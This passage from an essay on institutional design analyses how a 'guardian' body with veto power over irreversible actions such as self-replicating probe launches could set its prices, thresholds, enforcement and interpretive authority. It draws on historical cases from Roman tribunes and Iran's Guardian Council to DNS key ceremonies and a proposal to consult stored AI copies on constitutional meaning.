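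An override lowers the cap in the same way. If the backers can get one for certain by spending 20 on a campaign, they won't pay the holder more than 20. If a campaign costs 5 and has a 60% chance of success, it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 to them on average, so they will pay the holder up to 45 instead.

| Kind of veto | Most the holder can demand |
|---|---|
| Absolute, with no override | 100 |
| Absolute, with an override that has a 60% chance and costs 5 to attempt | 45 |
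| Absolute, with a certain override that costs 20 | 20 |
| Suspensive, with a delay that costs 8 | 8 |
| Suspensive, with a delay that lets a rival take the whole prize | 100 |

The last row matters a good deal for a guardian, because a suspensive veto limits what its holder can demand only if the project survives the delay. When two companies are racing to claim the same resource, a guardian that holds one of them back for a year may decide the race, so it can demand as much for its consent as if it could refuse forever. A British government whose bill runs into trouble a few months before an election is in a similar position. The guardian could reduce this problem by blocking every project of the same kind at once.

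Opponents of a project can pay too. A rival that would lose 60 if the project went ahead will offer up to 60 to have it blocked. Roughly this happened in Poland, where the number of veto-holders made the problem worse. Suppose ten people can each block a project alone, and their prices for doing so range from 5 to 50. An opponent has to pay only the cheapest of them, so a block costs 5. The backers have to satisfy all ten. If each holds out for 15 to let the project through, they want 150 in total for a project worth 100, and it fails even if none of them meant to stop it.

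A guardian may want something other than money in return for lifting a veto. Octavius turned down money, and Sextius and Licinius wanted laws. This kind of deal would probably tempt an honest guardian more than a bribe would. Its members might sincerely believe that a company applying to launch a probe should first pay for vaccines, or that a government should first free its political prisoners, and asking would feel like public service. But each successful demand would give them a say over something outside their mandate. The main reason for accepting a guardian with a bad moral outlook was that it couldn't act on its values, but trading vetoes would let it do so.

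### Choosing the terms

The veto should belong to several people jointly. If ten people each held a full veto, and each had an independent 10% chance of being open to bribery, the chance that someone could buy a block would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If a block required several of them to agree (a key threshold), bribing one would achieve little. But permission would become easier to buy, because an applicant would no longer have to win over all ten.

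Most blocks should be temporary, lasting for the maximum period that the mandate sets for that class of action. This limits what the guardian can demand for its consent when nobody is racing to act first, and it gives people who lose a decision a reason to wait instead of attacking the institution. An absolute veto makes sense for a few listed actions that would end everyone's chance to correct mistakes, just as the House of Lords can veto the postponement of elections. Launching a self-replicating probe that can't be recalled is an obvious candidate. The risk is that the most valuable projects may then face an absolute veto, the kind its holder can gain the most from.

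The guardian should have to give reasons for every block. Neither the tribunes nor the Polish deputies had to, and this made a veto easy to sell because its holder could withdraw it without contradicting himself. Suppose the guardian has published a finding that nobody could recall a probe. If the company then pays for a hospital, the probe still couldn't be recalled, and the guardian can't easily explain why it has changed its mind.

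Absolute vetoes can last without an override when their holders are too powerful to remove, like the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A guardian would be more like Octavius, who could be removed, so it needs an override for its own safety. The override shouldn't be easy, because the overriding body can vote again next year if it wrongly leaves a block in place, but may be unable to undo an action it wrongly allows. Requiring two votes by a large majority, a year apart, would give a temporary panic or a burst of lobbying time to fade. However, an override this hard does less to limit what the guardian can demand.

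A ban on trading vetoes for concessions is difficult to write because some conditions are legitimate. A guardian should be able to tell a company that it will lift the block on launching a probe once the probe has a receiver that makes it obey a recall signal. American land-use law has a test for separating such conditions from extortion. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a family rebuild a beach house only if it gave the public a path across its land. The Supreme Court held that a condition must serve the same purpose as a refusal would, and called one that doesn't "an out-and-out plan of extortion." Under the same rule, a guardian could ask only for changes that make the blocked action easier to undo or less likely to close off the future. It would also have to publish each condition and offer the same terms to every applicant in the same position.

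Some deals would still be secret, and some would reward the member only later, for example with a job after retirement. The Israeli law barred the commissioner from politics during his term and for a year afterward, and a guardian's members would need a longer ban that also covered working for applicants. A court can cancel a corrupt building permit and have the building torn down, but canceling a corrupt consent after a launch achieves nothing. This is one more reason for a waiting period after the guardian lifts a block.

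## Dividing detection, judgment and enforcement

A veto is useless unless someone notices the action in time, decides correctly that the mandate covers it, and can stop it. A single body could do all three quickly. For example, an inspector who found a self-replicating probe on a launch pad could lock the pad the same afternoon. But people who have spent months pursuing a suspicion tend to believe it, and an inspector who also ruled on the case would be judging their own work. A body that could both inspect and rule could also punish a company it disliked by inspecting it every week until it found something. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 already bars an official who investigates a case from helping to decide it in a formal hearing, although the rule exempts the heads of the agency.

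Inspectors also see much more when people let them in, and people are less willing to let in someone who can shut them down on the spot.

Separation slows the guardian down and also makes it miss more dangerous projects. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 10% of safe projects and miss 10% of dangerous ones, and a separate panel makes independent mistakes at the same rates. If both must agree before the guardian blocks a project, the chance of blocking a safe one falls to 1%, but the chance of letting a dangerous one through rises to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. The guardian could partly make up for this by having inspectors report weaker suspicions, since they would no longer have the final say.

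### One case from report to release

Suppose a company has permission to launch a probe that can't copy itself. Ten days before the launch, an inspector finds machinery on board that could build a second probe. The inspector's report describes the machinery, with photographs, and gives no opinion on whether the launch would be irreversible. The company gets a copy immediately. (All the timings in this example are invented.)

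By the next day, a few designated key-holders can impose a provisional 30-day hold. They only have to agree that the report is credible and that the launch would happen before anyone could rule on it. They can act on weaker evidence than a judge would need because the hold is short and stops only the launch. The company can keep testing and repairing the probe, much as section 7(d) of the Endangered Species Act lets applicants keep working during a consultation. The key-holders shouldn't be able to impose a second hold on the same evidence.

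On day 10, a panel that took no part in the inspection or the hold hears the case. The inspector appears only as a witness, and the company's engineers can argue that the machinery is for making spare parts. The panel rules on day 25 and publishes its reasons, though someone else may make the final decision on what the mandate covers. If the panel blocks the launch, it sends the ruling to the country that runs the launch site, which then refuses clearance.

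To get the block lifted, the company has to remove the machinery and let a different inspector check the probe. The panel then lifts the block, and the launch stays on hold for another two weeks in case anyone challenges that decision.

Without the hold, the panel would have ruled 15 days after the launch. The hold prevents this by making the company wait. The delay is usually tolerable, but the best time to launch toward Mars comes only about every 26 months, so even a 30-day hold can set a mission back by more than two years. A rival could try to cause such a setback with a well-timed false tip. The panel should therefore hear these time-sensitive cases first, and a wrongly delayed company should be able to claim from the compensation fund.

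### Inspectors who depend on others to act

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) detects possible nuclear tests and leaves governments to decide whether they were tests. Its 307 certified stations and laboratories monitor seismic waves, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret test on June 22, 2020. A US official put the time at 9:18 GMT and the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

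The CTBTO (2026) confirmed that its sensors had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It can identify nuclear tests only above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The two events were far smaller, so it couldn't tell what had caused them. China's ambassador in Vienna had already used an earlier CTBTO statement to rebut the accusation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2026).

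The treaty has procedures for resolving such disputes, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until it enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications from a list of 44 countries, although 178 countries have already ratified it. The sensors worked as designed, but more than five years later each government could still use the data to support its own case. A guardian that relied on remote sensors would need someone with the right to inspect the site whenever a signal was too weak to interpret.

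The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and its board of 35 countries can find that a country has broken its obligations and report it to the UN Security Council. On June 12, 2025, the board found Iran in non-compliance over questions that had been open for more than six years. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, dates the referral to September 9, 2026, almost 15 months after the finding. The previous time, in 2005 and 2006, the referral came about five months after the finding, according to MyJoyOnline.

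The IAEA's statute obliges the board to report such findings, according to the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), but the board did not do so in June 2025. It eventually voted to report Iran, with 23 countries in favor, eight abstaining, and China, Russia and Niger against (AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)). China and Russia can veto any penalties in the Security Council, and FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), a brief from an advocacy think tank, predicts that they won't support new ones. Iran hasn't let inspectors into the bombed sites since the strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

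This is some evidence that when countries haven't agreed on how to enforce a judgment, strong ones choose their own enforcement, and inspectors may then lose access. It is weaker evidence that a faster referral would have prevented the bombing, since hardly any procedure could finish in a day.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has changed its division of labor. In 2014 it sent a mission to Syria that could determine only whether someone had used chemical weapons. The next year the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify who had used them. According to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks*, the team blamed the Syrian government in four of the six incidents it investigated, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the extension of its mandate in 2017. The OPCW's member states then adopted *Addressing the Threat from Chemical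 Weapons Use* (2018), which had the OPCW's own staff identify users in Syria. The decision needed only two thirds of those voting, and no country had a veto. Russia objected in its Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of a team it hadn't created.

The new team establishes facts, and the OPCW's governing bodies still decide whether a country has violated the convention. The team can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, which makes it slow. On October 1, 2016, a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near a hospital in the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita, injuring at least 35 people. The fact-finding mission reported on the attack in January 2022. The OPCW (2026) attributed it to the Syrian air force four years later, after reviewing more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. By then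 Syria's president had been out of power for over a year, and only the new government had given the team full access to the country.

Finding the weapons was also slow. Space War reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria in 2026, although the country had agreed in 2013 to reveal its whole stockpile.

A finding that arrives nine years late can still help convict someone, but a guardian needs the finding before the launch. The 2018 vote does suggest that the guardian's founders shouldn't make the inspectors' mandate depend on a renewal that one member can veto, because that member may be protecting the country under inspection.

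### Splitting a power among several people

A provisional hold gives a lot of power to whoever can impose it. The guardian can divide that power among *n* people and require a threshold of *k* of them to agree. One way to do this is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979. If the secret is the number 7, the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and each holder gets one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7, but one holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to fix. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a holder with too few points learns nothing about the secret.

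Whoever combines the shares learns the whole secret, so this method is better for a backup than for regular use. The internet's root key, which lets computers check that the top level of the internet's address directory is genuine, relies on secret sharing only for its backup. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the key normally stays inside a secure device that works only when three of seven officers insert their cards. Seven other people hold shares for recovering the backup, and five of them are needed. All of these people must come from outside the organizations that run the root. The policy also publishes the PIN for every card (11223344), so the PIN evidently adds very little protection.

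The officers use the key at ceremonies that anyone can watch online. The files from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held on August 12, include signing logs both for going ahead with replacing the key and for backing out. A guardian could likewise hold a project until the means of reversing it were ready.

The right threshold depends on how likely key-holders are to be corrupt or unavailable. Suppose a guardian has seven key-holders and a threshold of four, and each holder has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. There are 35 ways to choose four people from seven, so the chance that exactly four are corrupt is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%. Adding the chances of five, six and seven brings it to 0.27%. If each holder also has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the same method gives the chance that too few can take part.

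| Keys needed, out of seven | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse the power | Chance that too few are available to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.018% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 15% |

A threshold of four keys guards equally against corruption and failure. Requiring six makes corruption almost impossible, but the power then fails about one time in seven.

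### When the holders fail together

These figures depend on the holders' failures being independent. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that a powerful government pressures all seven, and that each holder then has a 55% chance of giving in. Without that pressure, each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. Each holder's overall chance of being corrupt is still 10%, but the chance that at least four are corrupt rises from 0.27% to 6.1%, and the chance that at least six are rises from 0.0006% to 1.0%. Raising the threshold from four to six now makes it about six times less likely that enough holders are corrupt to meet it, compared with more than 400 times if they fail independently.

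The holders of the DNS root key were spread around the world to reduce risk, so travel restrictions would have kept them from attending the April 2020 ceremony, as ICANN, the organization responsible for the root, explains in *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* (Davies, 2020) reports that four of them handed their credentials to the operator's own staff. The holders took part by video, and the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

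This was a sensible response, and nothing suggests that anyone misused the credentials. But it gave them to the organization that the outside holders were meant to check. A guardian should choose deputies in advance who are not on its staff and are in different countries.

Davies also describes how, through no fault of the holders, a safe wouldn't open the day before the February 2020 ceremony. Drilling through the lock took about 20 hours. A guardian whose keys were in that safe might have been too late to block a launch two days away.

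Honest holders can also fail together if the same person deceives them. In April 2026 an attacker took over the powers of the security council at Drift, a finance project on the Solana blockchain, and stole about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The security firm BlockSec found that the attacker had tricked two of the council's five key-holders into signing malicious instructions, then saved the signed instructions to use later. Each of a guardian's key-holders should therefore get an independent explanation of what they are signing, and signatures should expire if unused within a day or two.

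### Keys to block and keys to release

The rules also have to specify what happens when nobody acts. The emergency council of ENS, a naming service on the Ethereum blockchain, is similar to a small-scale guardian because its main power is to cancel harmful proposals after a vote. Under the ENS (2026) rules, five of the council's eight members have to agree to cancel a proposal within two days. If fewer than five agree in that time, the proposal takes effect.

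The previous council needed only four members to cancel a proposal. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of being unavailable, the higher threshold cuts the chance that corrupt members can cancel a proposal from 0.50% to 0.043%, but raises the chance that too few members are available to stop an attack from 0.043% to 0.50%.

These thresholds offer little protection against someone who controls the appointments. In June 2026 Nick Johnson, an ENS co-founder who held about half of all the votes that token-holders had delegated, voted against renewing the council with its proposed members, and the renewal failed. The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* (2026) reports that he then wrote the proposal that put the next council in place and became one of its members.

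A guardian could reverse the default, so that an action stays blocked until enough holders release it. If every holder answers, this makes no difference in itself. With seven holders, for example, any two can block an action whether the rule requires two keys to block it or six to release it. But when holders don't answer, requiring keys to release an action stops dangerous actions that would go through under the other rule, though it also delays harmless ones.

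If absences are independent, requiring two keys to block an action looks much better than requiring six to release it. The blocking rule fails to stop a dangerous action only when at least six holders are missing, which happens 0.0006% of the time, whereas the release rule delays a harmless project 15% of the time. But someone planning a dangerous launch can cause absences, for instance by cutting communications for two days or launching during a war. To get past the release rule, they would have to persuade or deceive six people.

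The guardian should require keys to release the few launches that nobody could recall, because it can correct a wrongful delay but not a wrongful release. Every other action should go ahead unless enough holders block it. Requiring keys to release every project would come close to the frozen world that Hanson feared, and it would let holders refuse by doing nothing, without giving a reason.

A provisional hold could need only three of the seven keys. Corrupt holders could misuse that power 2.6% of the time, but only for 30 days. Lifting a hold early should take five keys or a ruling from the panel. If the panel hasn't ruled after 30 days, the project can proceed unless it is on the short list of launches that need keys to release. For those launches, a new panel should take over.

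Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, can impose a hold quickly but lifts it slowly. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows nine of the 12 members of the network's security council to act immediately in an emergency, but requires them to explain themselves afterward. A change to the network's software normally takes at least 42 days. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the council froze about $71 million in stolen cryptocurrency on April 20, 2026. The theft had happened the weekend before, so the thief could probably have moved the money long before an ordinary vote ended. In the discussion under Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), a commenter pointed out that Aave, a lending platform exposed to the same theft, relied on slower votes and couldn't adjust its settings before the damage spread.

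Releasing the money was harder. Arbitrum's voters approved the release in May with 90.96% support, but a court order had meanwhile stopped them from moving it, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed the money because public reports blamed North Korea for the theft. A court later allowed a vote on moving the funds while the case continued, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. A hold can attract new claims from people who had no part in the original dispute. A guardian's rules should therefore specify in advance who may object to a release and on what grounds. Otherwise, a company's creditors and rivals could keep a harmless probe on the ground for years.

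### Who stops the launch

The freeze also shows how much power it can take to stop one act. To reach the stolen money, Arbitrum's council rewrote part of the network's software so that it could impersonate the thief's account. It restored the original software afterward, but commenters noted that the same method could work against any account. The ENS council's power to cancel proposals is much narrower because the software itself enforces each cancellation.

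Limiting a guardian to blocking actions requires equipment that won't work without the guardian's approval. For example, a launch pad could stay locked until enough keyholders turned their keys, so the guardian would need no soldiers to stop a launch. But a lock can't prevent launches from a secret pad, and the country that owns the locked pad can break the lock.

A guardian with its own force would have to be able to defeat the strongest country it might need to stop. An army that strong can also demand money, close newspapers and protect its commanders from dismissal. Even if the mandate mentioned only a veto, everyone would know that the guardian could do more.

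A guardian without force has to rely on countries that control launch sites, fuel and communications to enforce its rulings. The design must also set how many of these countries have to agree. Suppose each of five powers has an 80% chance of supporting enforcement of a particular ruling, independently of the others. If all five must agree, the ruling is enforced only 33% of the time, compared with 94% if any three are enough. If any one can act alone, enforcement is almost certain, but a ruling that only one of them supports can also be enforced.

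Requiring support from three of the five powers seems best, provided that they can act only after the guardian's panel has ruled and only to stop the action named in the ruling. Their support won't be fully independent, though, because allies tend to protect one another. This arrangement might stop a company or a small country. But if one of the five wanted to launch the probe from its own territory, the other four might have to risk a war to enforce the guardian's veto, and they could reasonably decide not to.

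## Deciding who settles disputes over the limits of the mandate

Suppose a company builds a probe that can copy every part of itself except one chip, which has to come from Earth. The mandate lets the guardian block "self-replicating craft," and the company says its probe isn't one. If the guardian decides whether the probe counts, it sets the limits of its own power. A court could decide instead, but it would then have the final say over what the guardian can block, and adding a third body to check the court would only pass that power to the third body.

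Thomas Hobbes generalized this regress in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought it was a mistake to subject a sovereign to the laws, because that sets a judge above him with the power to punish him, and the judge then becomes a new sovereign. The new sovereign needs a third to punish him, "and so continually without end." The 19th-century legal theorist John Austin reached the same conclusion by defining law as a sovereign's command. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* explains that both men considered a limited sovereign a contradiction in terms, because nobody can literally command himself.

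The fact that nobody can correct a judge doesn't mean that the judge can do anything. If it did, a narrow mandate would be impossible, because its final interpreter would have no limits.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using an example from sport. An official scorer's rulings are final even when they are wrong. But the scorer is trying to apply a rule that the players also know, so they can tell when he makes a mistake. Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion," whose only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says, so he can't be wrong. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out, Hart accepts that judges have some discretion and denies only that it goes this far. In his view, a rule has a core of settled meaning and an unclear edge, and judges have a real choice only at the edge.

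A guardian with the last word might rule that a city hospital is a self-replicating craft. Everyone would know the ruling was wrong, but how they responded would matter more. Hart admitted that if players keep accepting plainly wrong rulings, they end up playing "scorer's discretion", a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

Hart's chapter *Sovereign and Subject* adds that a legal limit can be a lack of power rather than a duty that a superior enforces. If someone tries to sell a house they don't own, the sale has no effect, whether or not anyone punishes them. Similarly, the countries that enforce the guardian's rulings could treat a block on a hospital as void and do nothing. Hobbes might answer that those countries are now the judges, but they wouldn't gain the guardian's power by refusing to help it, and several of them would have to refuse. The danger is that they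 could also ignore a valid block by calling it void.

### A court or a president

In the last years of Germany's Weimar Republic, two jurists argued about who should have the final say on a constitution. Hans Kelsen had helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and was a judge on the country's constitutional court. In 1929 he argued that such a court should have the power to annul unconstitutional laws and government acts. Carl Schmitt, who later held posts under the Nazis, replied in a 1931 book that the job belonged to the president, and Kelsen answered him the same year.

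Vinx, in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, traces Kelsen's argument to his theory that nearly every legal act both applies a higher rule and leaves some choice. A judge applies a statute, and a parliament that passes a statute applies the constitution, only with more freedom. Everyone accepts that somebody should check whether junior officials act legally, so Kelsen saw no reason to exempt parliaments and cabinets. He described a constitutional court as a "negative legislator," since it can strike down laws but can't write them, much as the guardian can only block actions.

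*Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution* (Górnisiewicz, 2021) sets out Schmitt's objections to a constitutional court. In an ordinary criminal trial, the judge applies an existing rule to the facts. But constitutional clauses are often compromises between opponents, who may have chosen vague words because they couldn't agree. A judge who gives such a clause a definite meaning is finishing the drafters' work, which is legislation. Schmitt concluded that a constitutional court would make judges political without making politics more lawful. He also thought that courts react too late, whereas the president could act at once and had been elected by the whole nation.

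Kelsen accepted much of this. He thought that all judging involves some political choice, not just judging constitutional cases. He warned drafters against words like "justice," because a court that applied them could do almost anything. He even suggested letting the parties in parliament fill some of the court's seats in proportion to their strength, so that their influence would be open and the expert judges could concentrate on the law. But he thought the president was a much worse choice than a court. A president owes his election to particular parties, and Germany's main constitutional disputes were about the president's own emergency decrees, so Schmitt's guardian would have been judging his own case.

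The dispute soon became practical. On July 20, 1932, Chancellor Franz von Papen used a presidential emergency decree to remove the Social Democrat-led government of Prussia, the largest German state. Prussia sued in a special court for conflicts between the states and the federal government, and Schmitt was one of the federal government's lawyers. On October 25 the court ruled that the federal government couldn't permanently depose the Prussian ministers, but it left von Papen in control of Prussia's administration. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, Hermann Göring took over as commissioner for Prussia.

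According to Vinx, Kelsen blamed the court for deferring too much to the president, who was responsible for carrying out its judgments. A stronger court might not have done better. In *Guarding the Guardians*, published in The New Rambler, Frederick Schauer argues that Kelsen too easily assumed that officials would obey a court. Courts are also vulnerable to whoever controls their membership, and Kelsen lost his own seat on the Austrian court after a constitutional reform in 1929.

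Schmitt was right that vague clauses turn judges into legislators and that courts are slow. Neither point does much to support his choice of the president, who has to interpret the same vague clauses and in 1932 was effectively a party to the case. A guardian's founders can address vagueness with a list and measured thresholds, and delay with a provisional hold. In Prussia, von Papen kept control for the three months the judges took, and by then the new arrangement was hard to reverse.

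### How Iran's Guardian Council widened its mandate

Iran's Guardian Council is the best example of a blocking body that expanded its power by interpretation. Its 12 members serve six-year terms. The supreme leader appoints six clerics, and parliament elects six jurists from candidates nominated by the head of the judiciary, whom the leader also appoints. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Guardian Council*, the constitution gives the Council the power to check whether every law parliament passes is compatible with Islam and the constitution, to interpret the constitution by a supermajority, and to supervise elections.

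The Council vetoed between 27% and 40% of parliament's decisions in different periods, usually with little explanation. It still reviews every bill. In October 2026, members of parliament voted 174 to six to punish Iranians who speak to "hostile" foreign media, despite opposition from the cabinet. Euronews reported in *Iran parliament criminalises interviews with 'hostile' foreign media* (2026) that the bill still had to go before the Council.

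Iran's leaders limited this veto early, after the Guardian Council blocked land reforms they considered essential. In October 1981 Ayatollah Khomeini let an absolute majority of parliament pass emergency measures despite the Council's religious objections. When the Council kept resisting, he raised the requirement to two thirds in January 1982 but removed the Council's power to veto such measures. In 1988 he created the Expediency Council, which can approve a law that the Guardian Council has rejected. The Guardian Council's six clerics also sit on the Expediency Council, where they can vote in the state's interest for a law they rejected on religious grounds.

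These overrides covered laws, but the Council greatly expanded its power in elections. Article 99 of the constitution makes it responsible for "monitoring" them. Peace Mark reports that executive bodies originally approved or disqualified candidates, and that the Council looked into complaints from rejected candidates. On May 12, 1991, Gholamreza Rezvani asked the Council what Article 99 meant. He was himself a Council member, and the Council had put him in charge of supervising the next parliamentary elections.

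The Council answered ten days later. Iran Data Portal's *Interpretation of Article 99* reproduces its one-sentence reply, which gives no reasons. The Council held that its supervision was binding and covered every stage of an election, "including confirming or rejecting the qualifications of candidates."

Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the figures for the next three parliaments:

| Parliament | Applicants | Rejected | Share rejected |
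|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 3,150 | 1,110 | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 5,365 | 2,089 | 39% |
| 2000–2004 | 6,856 | 576 | 8% |

The drop in 2000 may be due to resistance from the interior ministry under President Khatami, a reformist. But the Council also claimed the power to cancel votes, and in that election it cancelled 726,266 in Tehran, a quarter of the city's total. Two losing conservatives then moved into winning places.

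In presidential elections, the Council approved seven of 592 applicants in 2021, according to Daily Sabah (2021), and six of 80 in 2024, with no appeals, according to The Iran Primer's *Candidates*. The presidential figures are weaker evidence of a widening mandate, because the constitution separately requires the Council to confirm that presidential candidates are qualified. But they do show how much discretion the word "qualified" gives the Council. In 2021 it refused to clear Masoud Pezeshkian, a former health minister who had sat in parliament for over a decade. It cleared him three years later, and he won. Before the 2021 election, the Council also issued a directive adding its own requirements, which the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Iran Election* calls unlawful.

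It is hard to know how much of this resulted from the 1991 interpretation. Executive bodies were already rejecting some candidates, and a supreme leader who controls most appointments could probably have excluded his opponents by another route. But a designer can still learn from the procedure, in which the Council took a question from its own member, with no opposing parties before it, and gave a final answer. American federal judges have declined since 1793 to give legal advice outside actual cases. The guardian's interpreter should follow the same rule, and only people outside the guardian should be able to bring a case.

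Approval by a legislature isn't enough of a safeguard either. International IDEA's *Model of electoral management* quotes a 1999 electoral law that adopted the broad reading of "monitoring" held by Iran's Guardian Council. The members of parliament at the time had been elected after the Council rejected 39% of the applicants. A guardian should therefore have no influence over who sits in any body that reviews its powers.

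### Disputes that nobody could finally settle

Some institutions work without giving anyone a clear final say. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force once it finds a "threat to the peace," which the UN Charter doesn't define. In 1945 the Charter's drafters decided not to give the International Court of Justice final authority to interpret it. They expected each UN body to interpret the parts it used, but added that an interpretation would not be binding if it wasn't "generally acceptable."

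In 1993 the Security Council created a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb and the first person to stand trial there, argued that the Council had no power to set up a court. The trial judges said they couldn't review the Council's decision, but in October 1995 the appeals judges held that they could. They found that the Council has wide discretion to identify a threat but isn't above the law, then ruled that it had acted within its powers. The ruling established a limit in principle but didn't constrain the Council in this case. The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since a ruling for Tadić would have abolished their own tribunal.

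The Lockerbie case came closer to a real conflict. In 1988 a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects. In March 1992 Libya sued both countries at the International Court of Justice, arguing that a treaty on aviation crimes let it try the men itself. The court held a hearing on Libya's request for temporary protection. Three days after the hearing ended, the Security Council found that Libya's conduct threatened the peace and ordered it to comply. The court then refused the request by 11 votes to 5, because duties under the UN Charter override those under other treaties.

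In 1998 the court ruled that it could hear the case, but the parties withdrew it in 2003 before the court had decided whether the Council had exceeded its powers. In June 1998, the Organization of African Unity resolved to stop observing the sanctions unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country, which they did in August. The African states probably did more to restrain the Council than the judges did, much as the drafters had expected in 1945. A guardian's enforcers could restrain it in the same way, but that would work best against blocks that powerful countries disliked.

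The European Union had a similar dispute about who has the last word. Its Court of Justice holds that it alone can declare an act of an EU institution invalid. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that the EU has only the powers its members gave it, so a German court can refuse to apply an act that plainly exceeds them. The two positions coexisted for decades. In December 2018, the EU court upheld a European Central Bank program that eventually bought over €2 trillion of government bonds. On May 5, 2020, the German court ruled by seven votes to one that the EU court's reasoning was so poor that its judgment didn't bind Germany. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed within three months that the program's benefits were proportionate to its economic side effects.

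The courts never resolved the underlying disagreement, and nobody openly gave way. The European Central Bank supplied documents through the German central bank, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021 the German court refused to order anything further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany, then dropped them that December after the German government formally recognized the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent a repeat.

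This ambiguity can make each side more careful, because each knows that the other might refuse to comply. But it worked in Europe partly because the bank could keep buying bonds while everyone looked for a solution. In a standoff over a probe, the rule on whether it can launch during the dispute would nearly decide the case. If the launch has to wait until the two sides agree, the guardian can win by refusing to agree, and if it doesn't have to wait, the company can end the dispute by launching.

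### Consulting a stored copy of the interpreter

MacAskill describes a way to keep an interpretation from changing at all. In his Forethought essay on path dependence, he imagines a dominant power that trains an AI to understand a constitution, with the goal of enforcing it, and stores copies of that AI in several places. The AIs that do the enforcing learn and change over time, so the power periodically reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. He compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means. He presents the scheme mainly as a way values could last indefinitely, though he thinks some treaties enforced like this would be good for both sides.

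In MacAskill's example, the AI might run the country, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and defer to the AI when the constitution's meaning is in dispute. A guardian with such backing would have the powers that its founders meant to withhold, so they would want the AI only to be consulted on disputes over meaning.

A stored copy, used only as an adviser, could fix the slow drift between human interpreters. If judges served for 30 years each, a 10,000-year reflection would span about 333 generations of them. If each generation read the mandate as covering 1% more than the last, it would end up covering about 27 times as much (1.01^333), without any judge doing anything outrageous. A stored copy starts from the same place in every case, and nobody can lobby it between cases. Rival powers might also accept it more readily than each other's judges if both could inspect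 it before they signed. MacAskill notes that this depends on future progress in understanding how AIs work internally.

However, a copy that knows nothing about the last thousand years has to learn about the case, and whoever summarizes it can influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. This deals well with random errors. If nine copies each have an independent 10% chance of ruling wrongly, the chance that a majority does is only 0.09%. But if their training gave all nine the same mistaken idea of "irreversible," they will all make the same mistake.

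It can also be hard to tell drift from learning. In 1791 Madison argued that Congress had no power to charter a national bank, and Hamilton argued that it did, so copies of the two men would have given opposite answers. In 1816 Madison, by then president, signed a law creating a second national bank, partly because the country had long accepted the first. A copy of Madison from 1791 might have called this a betrayal, though the older Madison thought he had good reasons. Finnveden and colleagues propose a test for drift: whether a less-informed copy, after hearing a fair summary, is confident that a better-informed copy has broken a rule the less-informed one never wanted broken. Under that test, the younger Madison could overrule the older one.

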